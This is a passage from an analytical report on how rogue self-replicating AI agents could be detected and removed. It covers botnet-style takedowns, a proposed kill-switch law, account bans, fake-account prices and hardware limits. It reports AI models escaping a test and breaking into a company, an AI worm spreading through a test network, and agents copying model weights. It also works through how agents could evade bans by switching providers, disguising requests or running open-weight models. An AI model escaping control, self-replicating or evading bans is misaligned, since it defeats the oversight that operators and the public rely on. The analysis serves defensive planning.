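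### Who would do this work against AI agents

Registries would matter much less, because an agent that runs its own model may not need a domain name. The companies that own the computers would matter more.

| Task | Against botnets | Against AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the software | security companies, universities | the same, with help from the model's developer |
| Finding copies | sinkhole operators | cloud companies, AI developers, victims |
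| Stopping them | registries, hosting companies, police | cloud and hosting companies, AI developers, police |
| Warning owners | Shadowserver, internet providers | the same, for agents on stolen machines |
| Going to court | Microsoft, prosecutors | cloud companies, prosecutors |
| Bringing everyone together | ICANN, for domain names | no obvious equivalent |

Cloud companies would be well placed to carry out takedowns because they know which customers are paying for which machines, and they can switch a machine off without anyone else's permission. AI developers could close the accounts of agents that use their models. They might also recognise their own model by its behaviour on someone else's server, but they couldn't stop it from running there.

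Coordination is the most worrying gap. The Conficker group had to reach about 110 registries, and ICANN already had some contact with nearly all of them. MaxiDed's merchants rented servers from 394 hosting companies, and no organisation has similar contact with all of those. Coordinating takedowns would be easier if rogue agents needed processors that only a few large companies rent out.

Cloud companies and AI developers are also competitors, and the information they would need to share is about their customers. The Conficker group dealt with a milder version of this problem by storing its sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, a university that members regarded as neutral. Some members worried that cooperating could break competition law. They advised future groups to settle the rules for sharing information before an emergency.

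Courts might also have to adapt. A lawsuit needs a defendant, and no one can sue an AI agent. A company could perhaps sue the unknown people who launched the agents, but it may be that no person launched them. Warrants look simpler, since deleting an agent from a hacked American computer would resemble what the FBI has already done to botnets.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a proposal in Congress, could make agents easier to notice. It would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A rogue agent would not identify itself honestly, but if most legitimate agents did, hosting companies would have a reason to look more closely at the others.

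### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the American government order an AI company to slow or shut down its system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, a member would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

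A similar bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, has already stalled in the Senate. It would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent in September and didn't get it. Bill Gates opposes the whole approach and would prefer mandatory monitoring. According to Giella, Gates told NBC that the debate was premature because AI systems could not yet take over computers by themselves and resist being switched off. Agents have broken into real companies' systems since July 2026, and in the laboratory they have copied themselves onto other machines, but Gates is right that none is known to have resisted removal for long.

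The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would apply to a company only if its system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and the company earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident, during which a population doubling every 28 days would grow by about 45%.

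After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to court, but the request to reconsider would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

These powers would work well against agents that call a company's model through an account, because the company could stop them all at once, but they would not reach a copy running on someone else's computer. The bill counts a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident. But the government could then give orders only to the company that had lost control of the model, not to a cloud company hosting a copy or the owner of a hacked server. The company would have to preserve its records, which might help investigators recognise the copy, but somebody else would have to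 find it and switch it off.

Agents built on open-weight models could fall outside the bill altogether. The model that copied itself through four countries in the experiment by Air and colleagues is small and almost certainly took far less than $100 million worth of computing to train. The department could revise the definitions each year, taking into account how developers release their weights. But even a broader definition would not let a developer switch off copies that other people have already downloaded.

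The bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models got out, because the bill defines one kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and the test involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

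## Account bans and ban evasion

Facebook removes hundreds of millions of fake accounts every quarter, and people open new ones about as fast. On many platforms, getting a fake account past the phone check costs a few cents, so a ban does little unless it comes quickly or the account is hard to replace. Bans may work better against AI agents that call a company's model through an account, because such an agent can do nothing without a model. Bans would be much less effective once agents could do the same work with models that no single company controls.

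### How platforms find fake accounts

Platforms check new users at sign-up, watch for bad behaviour afterwards and look for links between accounts. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) tested all of these defences at Twitter. With the company's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 fake accounts from 27 sellers over ten months.

The sellers got past the sign-up checks, but the checks slowed them down and raised their costs. Twitter sometimes demanded a CAPTCHA, and 92% of the sellers' attempts then failed. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, and those without one cost $30. Phone checks seemed to raise prices more. Sellers charged about 10 cents for a Facebook account without a verified phone number and between 45 cents and $1.50 for an account with one.

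Twitter caught most spammers by their behaviour, such as posting links to spam or forming hundreds of connections in a short time. This method can't catch an account that hasn't done anything yet. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. Sellers could therefore stockpile accounts, and they typically held each one for a month before selling it.

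Sellers were vulnerable to detection because their accounts could be linked. Each seller used software to register accounts in bulk, and the software left patterns in the names, the browser details and the time taken to fill in the form. The researchers trained a program on the accounts they had bought, and it flagged several million more. When they checked a sample of these by hand, almost all were fake.

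A platform could catch more fakes by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also ban more real users. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at about 91% across all kinds of rule-breaking, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. Bans can also cost a platform money. PPC Land (2026) cites New York Times reporting that Meta let advertisers collect 8 to 32 strikes for financial fraud before it closed their accounts. It also cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta had expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue to come from ads for scams and banned goods.

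### A billion removals and a stable remainder

Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. In a report on its work against disinformation in Europe, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up 5% of Facebook's daily users worldwide that quarter. The table also includes Meta's figures for the first half of the year.

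| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts acted against | Estimated share of users who were fake |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Meta changed how it calculated the share of fake accounts halfway through the year, so the rise from 3% to 5% may not be real. But removing 3.5 billion accounts didn't bring the share close to zero. Meta also told the committee that its systems found 99.9% of the fakes in the fourth quarter before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta acted against, so it doesn't measure how many fakes Meta missed.

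A steady remainder is what one would expect if people keep opening fake accounts and each lasts for a while. If *a* new fakes appear per day and last L days on average, the number present at any time settles at

N = aL.

Suppose Facebook has two billion daily users and 5 per cent of them are fake, which would be 100 million accounts. Meta removed about 12 million fake accounts a day in the fourth quarter, so the average fake would last a little over eight days.

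Perhaps very few fakes last close to eight days, though. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company detects millions of fake accounts a day, often within minutes of their creation. (It also blocks millions of sign-up attempts, which it leaves out of its totals.) If 99% of the 12 million daily fakes lasted an hour and the other 1% lasted 830 days, there would still be about 100 million at any time, nearly all of them long-lived. Meta could then double its removals by catching twice as many clumsy fakes, and the number remaining would hardly change.

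Removal totals also depend on how hard attackers try. PPC Land's yearly totals for Facebook range from 2.6 billion in 2023 to 6.5 billion in 2019 and 2021, with no steady trend. A high total could come from better detection or from a surge in new fake accounts. Some fake accounts are also harmless, since Meta's definition includes personal profiles that people create for their pets or businesses.

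### Short-lived accounts and long-lived campaigns

Abuse can continue for months even when each account lasts about a day. In *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, Thomas, Grier and colleagues (2011) studied more than 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. They found that the median account lasted one day and that Twitter caught 77% of the accounts within a day of their first tweet. But the accounts sent 80 million tweets, or more than 70 each on average, and five campaigns that controlled a total of 145,000 accounts kept going for months.

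The campaigns continued while Twitter was removing their accounts, although most of the accounts did not last. The study covers only accounts that Twitter caught, so spam accounts in general probably lasted somewhat longer.

People with a strong enough motive also come back after large removals. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a terrorist organisation that tried to re-establish itself on Meta's platforms, where Meta removed about 9,000 of the group's accounts and other assets. Meta (2026) announced in December that it had removed over 1.8 million accounts in three months, or about 20,000 a day, on suspicion of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images).

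### Twitter suspends the sellers' stock

The 2013 study also tested what happens when a platform suspends sellers' accounts in bulk. Twitter used the researchers' program to suspend an estimated 95% of the accounts the 27 sellers had registered, including many they had already sold. It started with small batches and watched for complaints from real users. Twitter received appeals for only 0.08% of the suspended accounts, and 93% of those appeals were for fake accounts.

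The researchers immediately placed new orders with the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received. One seller told them that all the sellers had lost their stock, and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts.

Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and only 54% were useless. The sellers had registered new ones. Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in prices at any point. But at the usual price of 4 cents per account, each working account cost about 40 cents just after the suspension (0.04/0.10) and about 9 cents two weeks later (0.04/0.46). Buyers who could get dead accounts replaced for free would have paid less.

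Twitter had removed the sellers' existing fake accounts, but they could still create more. The researchers concluded that lasting disruption would require catching fake accounts at signup, and began working with Twitter on that. Even shutting down all 27 sellers would have left most of the spam, because in a typical month they had registered only 10 to 20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

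### What the price of an account reveals

If a platform makes fake accounts harder to create, sellers should charge more for them. The price is therefore a rough measure of enforcement that doesn't depend on the platform's own figures. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, introduced an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a platform's phone check. The index covers more than 500 platforms and almost every country.

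In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attributed the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Prices also varied by platform, from about 8 cents for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

These prices suggest that phone checks have not become much harder to beat. In the 2013 study, sellers offered phone verifications in bulk for 10 to 15 cents each, close to the 2025 price of passing many platforms' checks. The comparison is rough because the sellers and platforms differ.

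Price is an imperfect measure because demand also affects it. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying more accounts. Quality also varies between sellers. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both charged 26 cents, a successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second.

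Strict rules in one country may move the trade in accounts to other countries. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from elsewhere. A buyer who wants to reach people in a country where Facebook accounts are expensive can use one registered where they are cheaper. National rules have more effect on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from.

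Police can also attack the supply of phone numbers. On 10 October 2025, European police raided a SIM farm, a set of devices that hold thousands of SIM cards and receive the codes platforms send to new users. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports 26 searches in Latvia. According to CyberScoop, police seized 1,200 devices containing 40,000 active cards, and the service had supplied numbers to people in more than 80 countries. Police arrested seven suspects and took down five servers, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025).

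The 49 million accounts come to more than 1,200 per seized card. That is plausible because one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and the operators had probably used many other cards before the raid. Platforms would still have to find and close the accounts after the cards were seized. The Cambridge study's data end before the raid, so they can't show whether it raised the price of fake accounts.

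### The cost of replacing banned accounts

A low price matters less if accounts don't last. If a working account costs p dollars and lasts L days on average, keeping one open by replacing it after each ban costs p/L dollars a day. The table applies this to three of the Cambridge prices, assuming that every verification works and the buyer has no other costs.

| Price of a verification | Account lasts an hour | Lasts a day | Lasts 30 days |
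|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (Russia) | $1.92 a day | $0.08 a day | under 1 cent a day |
| $0.26 (United States) | $6.24 a day | $0.26 a day | about 1 cent a day |
| $4.93 (Japan) | $118 a day | $4.93 a day | $0.16 a day |

The agent described earlier has $2.40 a day left after paying its other costs. At the American price, replacing banned accounts would use up all of that only if accounts lasted less than about 2.6 hours. At the Japanese price, it would do so if they lasted two days. Halving the time an account survives costs the agent as much as doubling the price, so a company that can't make its accounts expensive can get the same result by closing them sooner.

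When a paid service bans an account, the agent may lose prepaid credit as well as the price of the phone check. Suppose the agent puts $5 of credit on each new account and loses half of it, on average, when the company bans the account. Each ban then costs $2.76, which is $2.50 in credit plus $0.26 for a phone check at the American price. An agent that lost an account every day would run at a loss.

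### Bans by AI and cloud companies

According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, sellers already offer phone verifications for OpenAI and for Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing. But phone verification is only one of the checks a company might make, so being able to buy it cheaply is weak evidence that a rogue agent could keep a paid account open.

AI companies have an advantage over social networks because they can examine what a customer asks the model to do. Anthropic used this against a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about 30 organisations using its Claude model. After detecting the campaign in September 2025, the company spent about ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them. That is faster than botnet takedowns, which have taken months, but it doesn't include the time before Anthropic noticed, and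 the group had succeeded against a few of its targets. A population of agents that each made a copy every 20 days on average would grow by about 65% in ten days if nobody removed any.

A ban removes an abuser's access to the model but leaves their other resources intact. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators also ran a front research centre with local staff in Latin America, and that centre could continue operating without ChatGPT.

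Some abusers have no account with the AI company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in November 2026 that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models, as well as cheap open models. Banning a reseller can cut off all its customers at once, much as the action against NetNut affected the many brands that sold access to it. But those customers can look for another reseller, and the AI company may not know who they are.

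Closing the account that pays for an agent's server would also stop the agent, at least until a copy started elsewhere. But hosting companies often don't know what they are hosting, as with MaxiDed's servers. An AI company that recognised the agent's requests could act much sooner.

### Agents made of text files

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes the agents most exposed to account bans. They consist of a few text files of instructions and memory, and they rely on a company's model. The post was a response to OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out long tasks for a user.

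The post's harmless example is an agent whose owner asks it to make a copy of itself. Overnight, it uses her hosting account to set up a server, moves its files there and starts OpenClaw. Such copying becomes a problem if nobody controls the copies, or if they run scams to pay their bills. The files are at most about a millionth the size of a large model's weights, so this kind of copying takes much less skill than stealing a model.

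For that reason, *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that these agents will appear before models that copy their own weights. It also predicts that they will do less harm, roughly on the scale of computer viruses. RepliBench, a set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published slightly earlier, in April 2025, already included agents that copy themselves but depend on a company's model.

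An account ban is the main way to remove such agents because it can stop many of them at once. Deleting one agent's server leaves the other copies running, but closing an account stops every copy that uses it, wherever the servers are. Copies with separate accounts would survive the first ban, but they would be sending the company much the same text, so once it had caught one it might find the others. The researchers at Twitter found millions of accounts in a similar way, from the patterns their sellers had left.

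That search would get harder over time because copies would look less alike as they edited their files, and some might disguise their requests, according to the post. Many people also use OpenClaw legitimately, and their agents make similar calls to the same models. The post says that telling acceptable agents from unacceptable ones may become very difficult, and a company that banned the wrong accounts would cut off paying customers.

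Whether bans could stop such a population from growing depends on how long each account lasts and how often an agent can replace one. Suppose that accounts last L days on average and that after each ban the agent gets a new account with probability r. It then goes through 1/(1 − r) accounts on average, and survives for

L / (1 − r) days.

If accounts last 10 days on average and an agent manages to replace a banned one half the time, the agent survives for an average of 20 days. If it copies itself every 20 days, it makes one copy in that time, which is just enough to keep the population level. An agent that replaces banned accounts nine times in ten survives for an average of 100 days and makes five copies. The company could stop that growth by closing accounts within two days on average, or by making new ones harder to open. This assumes that every copy has its own account, which is the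 least favourable case for the company.

### Moving to another model

A banned agent could also go to a different company. OpenClaw agents can work with any model from any provider, according to the post, so a ban by one company removes an agent only if the others refuse it or their models can't do the job. Suppose each company would independently recognise and refuse the agent half the time. Three companies would all refuse it 12.5% of the time, and ten would all refuse it about 0.1% of the time. If the companies shared what they knew about banned agents, their refusals would no longer be independent, and once one company caught an agent, all of them might refuse it.

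According to the March 2026 post, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long. That would give the few companies offering them a great deal of power over these agents. This advantage was bound to be temporary and has probably shrunk since. The open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested was fairly small, although self-copying is a much shorter task than surviving for months.

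With an open-weight model, an agent could get around a ban by the model's developer in two ways. It could buy access from any other company that offers the model. It would still need an account, but the developer could not cut it off, and defenders would have to persuade every such company to ban the agent. Or it could run the model itself, without any model account, if it could get a powerful enough machine.

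Either move has drawbacks. A different model might interpret the agent's files differently or be worse at the work that earns its income. The agent also has to prepare before it is banned, because it can't plan anything once it loses its only model. An agent banned in its first few days might have no backup, while one that had been running for months would have had plenty of time to arrange one.

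The post therefore recommends that companies prepare before such agents spread. AI companies would work out how to recognise and block the agents' requests, hosting companies would look for servers that call AI models unusually often, and payment companies would decide when to demand proof of identity. The post also proposes testing whether current agents can open and pay for a hosting account, then keep themselves running on it for a week.

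## How much computing an AI agent needs compared with a bot

A bot can run on almost any device with an internet connection, but the leading open-weight model of late 2026 needs about 16 data-centre processors. Models small enough to run on one gaming card trail the best models by six to twelve months on common tests, and possibly by more than a year in real use. The need for powerful hardware therefore limits agents that run their own models, as Rohlf argued, but not agents that rent access to a company's model. This limit is strict for the most capable agents but is loosening for less capable ones.

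### The size of a bot and the size of a model

A bot needs little computing power because its work is simple. Mirai looks for other devices to infect, waits for orders and sends junk traffic. Programs of this kind take up roughly 100 kilobytes, and the entire SQL Slammer worm was 376 bytes. A cheap camera has room to spare for such a program, and its owner sees the same picture as before.

An agent that runs its own model needs the model's weights as well. If a model has P parameters and stores each in q bits, the weights take up

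S = P × q / 8 bytes,

and sending them over a connection of r bits per second takes 8S / r seconds.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how large S can be. Anyone has been able to download and run it since early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). It has 2.8 trillion parameters (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), which take up about 1.4 terabytes (TB) at 4 bits each. The real files are probably a little larger, because 4-bit formats store some extra numbers alongside the weights. Kimi K3, the July model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro, takes up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and the table uses that figure for both models.

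| What has to be copied | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A small bot | about 100 kilobytes | under a hundredth of a second |
| A model with 27 billion parameters, at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes |
| The largest model Palisade's agents copied | 119 GB | 2.6 hours |
| A model with one trillion parameters, at 4 bits | 500 GB | 11 hours |
| Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro | 1.56 TB | 35 hours |

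Home connections often upload more slowly than this. At 20 megabits per second, a home computer would take a week to send Kimi K3.1 Pro to another machine. But a data centre with a 10-gigabit connection could send it in about 21 minutes, so copying time is a much weaker limit in places that can run such a model.

### How many machines could hold the largest model

Memory is a harder limit than copying time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the Kimi K3 model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. These parameters come from groups called experts. The next token may need different experts, so the processors have to keep all of them in memory.

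An H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 GB of memory. Kimi K3's weights alone need 12 of them (1,560 / 141 ≈ 11.1), and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes the model running on two servers with eight H200s each. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with a widely used program, also recommends two H200 servers. A single server with eight of the newer B300 processors can also hold the model.

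Renting that much hardware is expensive. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s, which are older processors, at $5 to $8 an hour. At the same price per processor, 16 would cost $40 to $64 an hour, while the agents in the earlier examples paid $1 an hour.

The number of processors in the world roughly limits the number of hosts. A million processors like the H200, in groups of 16, could hold at most 62,500 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If ten million were in use, a round figure chosen for illustration, they would have room for 625,000 copies, but their owners' and customers' work would already take up nearly all of it. If agents could get into 1% of the groups, the number of usable hosts, K, would be 6,250. With b at 0.05 and m at 0.025 per day, the population would level off at half of K, or about 3,100. By comparison, BadBox 2.0 infected more than 10 million television devices.

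This ceiling is on the number of copies of the model, and one copy can serve many agents at once. There could therefore be far more agents than hosts, but defenders who shut down one host would stop every agent that relied on it, unless those agents could switch to another.

Agents could also use more machines if they accepted slower work. At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB, which the machine has to read for every token. A large database server might have 2 TB of ordinary memory and read 500 GB a second, so without a graphics processor it could produce at most about ten tokens a second, which is slow but usable. A home computer that kept the parameters on a fast solid-state drive, reading 7 GB a second, would need more than seven seconds per token.

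### Splitting a model across home devices

Someone who controlled thousands of home computers might try to divide the model among them. The RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, so 49 of them could hold Kimi K3's weights. But the cards would have to work one after another, because a model produces each token by passing numbers through its layers in order and can't start the next token until it finishes the last. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, or about two per card, so every token would require 49 trips across the internet, including the return to the first card. If each trip took 50 milliseconds, one token would take about 2.5 seconds.

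Faster connections would barely speed up writing, because each card passes only about 14 kilobytes per token to the next (7,168 numbers of two bytes each) and most of the delay comes from distance and routing. Connection speed matters more for reading. To read 100,000 tokens of web pages and error messages, an agent would have to send about 1.4 GB from each card to the next, which takes nearly ten minutes at 20 megabits per second.

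The cards could instead share the work within each layer and compute at the same time, but they would have to exchange results about twice per layer, or 186 times per token. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, that takes more than nine seconds per token. Processors inside one server can do the same exchanges in millionths of a second. Hyperstack, which rents out processors, reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on systems of 64 or more processors joined by very fast links.

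The table compares how long it would take to write 100,000 tokens, a plausible amount for a long hacking task. The data-centre row assumes 50 tokens a second, and the other rows use the estimates above.

| Where the model runs | Time per token | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre processors | 0.02 seconds | about half an hour |
| Server with 2 TB of ordinary memory | 0.1 seconds | about 3 hours |
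| 49 gaming cards in different homes | 2.5 seconds | about 3 days |
| One home computer with a fast drive | 7.4 seconds | about 9 days |

Home computers also go offline. If each of the 49 were available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 49 would be available at once only 61% of the time. At 95% each, the figure falls to 8%. The group would need spare machines holding the same layers, and each spare would be another machine for defenders to find.

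Real systems have reached useful speeds with smaller models. In 2022 Petals, a public project for pooling volunteers' graphics cards, ran a model with 176 billion parameters over the internet at about one token a second. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters, although it uses fewer of them for each token. Newer software can save time by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. It can also keep every card busy with different agents' requests. In this example, that would raise the total to about 20 tokens a second, but each agent would be as slow as before.

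Hobbyists avoid most of the delay by connecting machines in the same room. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter about running AI at home, gives 128 GB as the most memory a single home machine offers. Kimi K3 would need at least 13 such machines, and few households own that many. So a rogue agent would probably do better with a small model on one computer than with a large model spread over many homes.

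### The University of Toronto's worm

The AI worm mentioned earlier, built by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions, shows how agents might use small devices without running a model on them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a closed test network of 33 machines, each with at least one known kind of weakness. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released a single agent into the network and left it alone for seven days. The agent's model fits on one graphics processor.

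On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Because the worm could read published warnings, it also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. Rapid patching would therefore matter more against such a worm than against a traditional one.

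Machines with a suitable processor could run the model themselves. Copies on weaker machines, such as internet-connected devices, sent their queries to one of these machines. The agents therefore needed only a few powerful hosts to make use of many weak ones, which partly avoids the hardware limit.

Guan and colleagues say that the worm had no single point of failure, because copies could switch to another processor if one disappeared. But a copy on a camera can't plan once every processor it can reach is gone. It then resembles an ordinary bot that has lost its command server, and defenders could disrupt it in much the same way. In the terms used for peer-to-peer botnets, isolation would remove nearly all of its copying rate, so s would be close to 1.

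The experiment is weaker evidence of how fast a worm would spread on the internet. If the number of copies had grown exponentially from one to 20.4 in a week, it would have doubled every 1.6 days, a copying rate of about 0.43 per day. But every machine was vulnerable, nobody was removing copies, and no security software was running. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, and the agent spent as long on the machines it couldn't infect as on those it could, the rate would fall to about 0.04 per day, close to the 0.05 used in earlier examples.

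The runs also began with the model already working on processors outside the test network, which represented earlier victims, so they don't show that a worm could find its first processors unaided. However, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect or remove, so a criminal's version might last longer. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

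### Why Palisade's success rate rose

In the Palisade tests described at the start, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year. The detailed results show that the earlier models were already good at breaking in and that most of the improvement came in moving and starting the model.

| Model | Release | Runs without a refusal | Took full control | Copied the weights | Started a working copy |
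|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

Opus 4 took over the target every time but usually failed to transfer the 119 GB of weights. Opus 4.5 usually managed the transfer and then failed to get the model running. The model's size and complexity had been an obstacle to self-replication, but within nine months a newer agent could overcome it in most runs.

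The 81% refers to Claude copying Qwen's weights, so it doesn't show that Claude could copy itself. Claude's own weights were out of its reach and are probably much larger. The Decoder also points out that the experiment tested whether models could replicate, not whether they were inclined to. Palisade had instructed them to replicate.

The transfer was easier than it would be over the internet, because in these runs one physical server simulated both the attacking machine and its target. The run across four countries used the internet, but with a smaller model.

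### The critics' replies

Security experts objected that the targets were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted by Landymore, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues largely concede the point. Each target had one simple flaw, lacked the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company might use, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. They think the main difficulty in the real world would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which they didn't test.

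This objection is a reason to expect a lower copying rate, but not a rate of zero. Botnets have found millions of badly protected devices, but servers with expensive processors are much rarer and probably better protected. The success of botnets is therefore weak evidence that agents would find enough of these servers.

The other objection is that the traffic would expose the agent. O'Reilly said that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new victim would make a lot of noise. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs too many resources. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

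Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and those companies own most of the machines that could run a large model. A 119 GB transfer would stand out in an accountant's office but perhaps not in a data centre. Defenders there would do better to check whether anyone had authorised a new model than to look only at traffic volume. In a few runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. Companies can record or block such downloads on machines that don't need them.

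Air and colleagues also argue that agents could outrun detection. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of ten days to notice an intrusion, according to 2024 figures they cite. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, and one that moved 100 GB and kept a processor busy might be easier to spot. Whether ten days is too slow also depends on how often agents find a new host. If each agent made a copy every hour, the population would grow rapidly, but at one copy every 20 days, as in the earlier examples, it would die out.

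### How far small models trail the best ones

Epoch AI, a research group, compared the best models with those that can run on one RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500. In data through August 2025, the small models matched what the best models achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warns that developers may tune small models for particular tests, so the real gap could be somewhat longer.

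Evidence on larger open-weight models suggests how much longer the gap for single-card models might be. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. If private tests lengthened the gap for single-card models in the same proportion, Epoch's estimate of 6 to 12 months would become about 11 to 22 months.

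Ahmad Osman's forecast at a 2026 conference falls within that range. He predicted that a model running on a 32 GB gaming card will match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, in late 2027, about 18 months after he spoke, and he called this conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 was not the best open model even in July 2026. In Moonshot's comparison, it scored 13 on a test of very long programming tasks, while Kimi K3 scored 42.

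But self-replication doesn't require the best model. In Palisade's tests, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 19% for the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has more than four times as many parameters. The difference could be partly due to chance or to the different software that ran the two models. Of two other Qwen models with 35 billion parameters each, the older succeeded in none of 25 runs and its successor in 4 of 31.

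The Qwen3.6-27B runs used a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. The model should fit on a gaming card if compressed to 4 bits per parameter, but compression can make a model less reliable, and Palisade didn't test a compressed version. In Anthropic's October experiments, models with up to 30 billion parameters still struggled to complete the whole process, which also suggests that single-card agents were not yet dependable in late 2026.

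The largest open models had stayed at around one trillion parameters before Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. An agent that uses the best available model therefore needs more hardware than it did a year ago, but one that needs only a fixed level of ability needs less. Models can also improve without growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro has as many parameters as K3 but did better on a ranking based on more than 17,500 real tasks, as 问舟 reports.

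Agents that rent their machines benefit from falling prices too. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on demanding tests had fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. If an agent's computing costs fell fivefold, from $5 an hour to $1, it could make a profit on an income of $1.50 an hour. But cheaper AI would also lower what customers pay for the work an agent can do, and if the agent's income fell as fast as its costs, it would be no closer to covering them.

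### More hosts and less attentive owners

Smaller models would increase the number of possible hosts even if nobody built more processors. A million H200s can hold 62,500 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or one copy for every 16 H200s, while a single H200 can hold several copies of a 27-billion-parameter model. Gaming computers would then add many more hosts, and their owners are less likely than a cloud company to watch for intruders.

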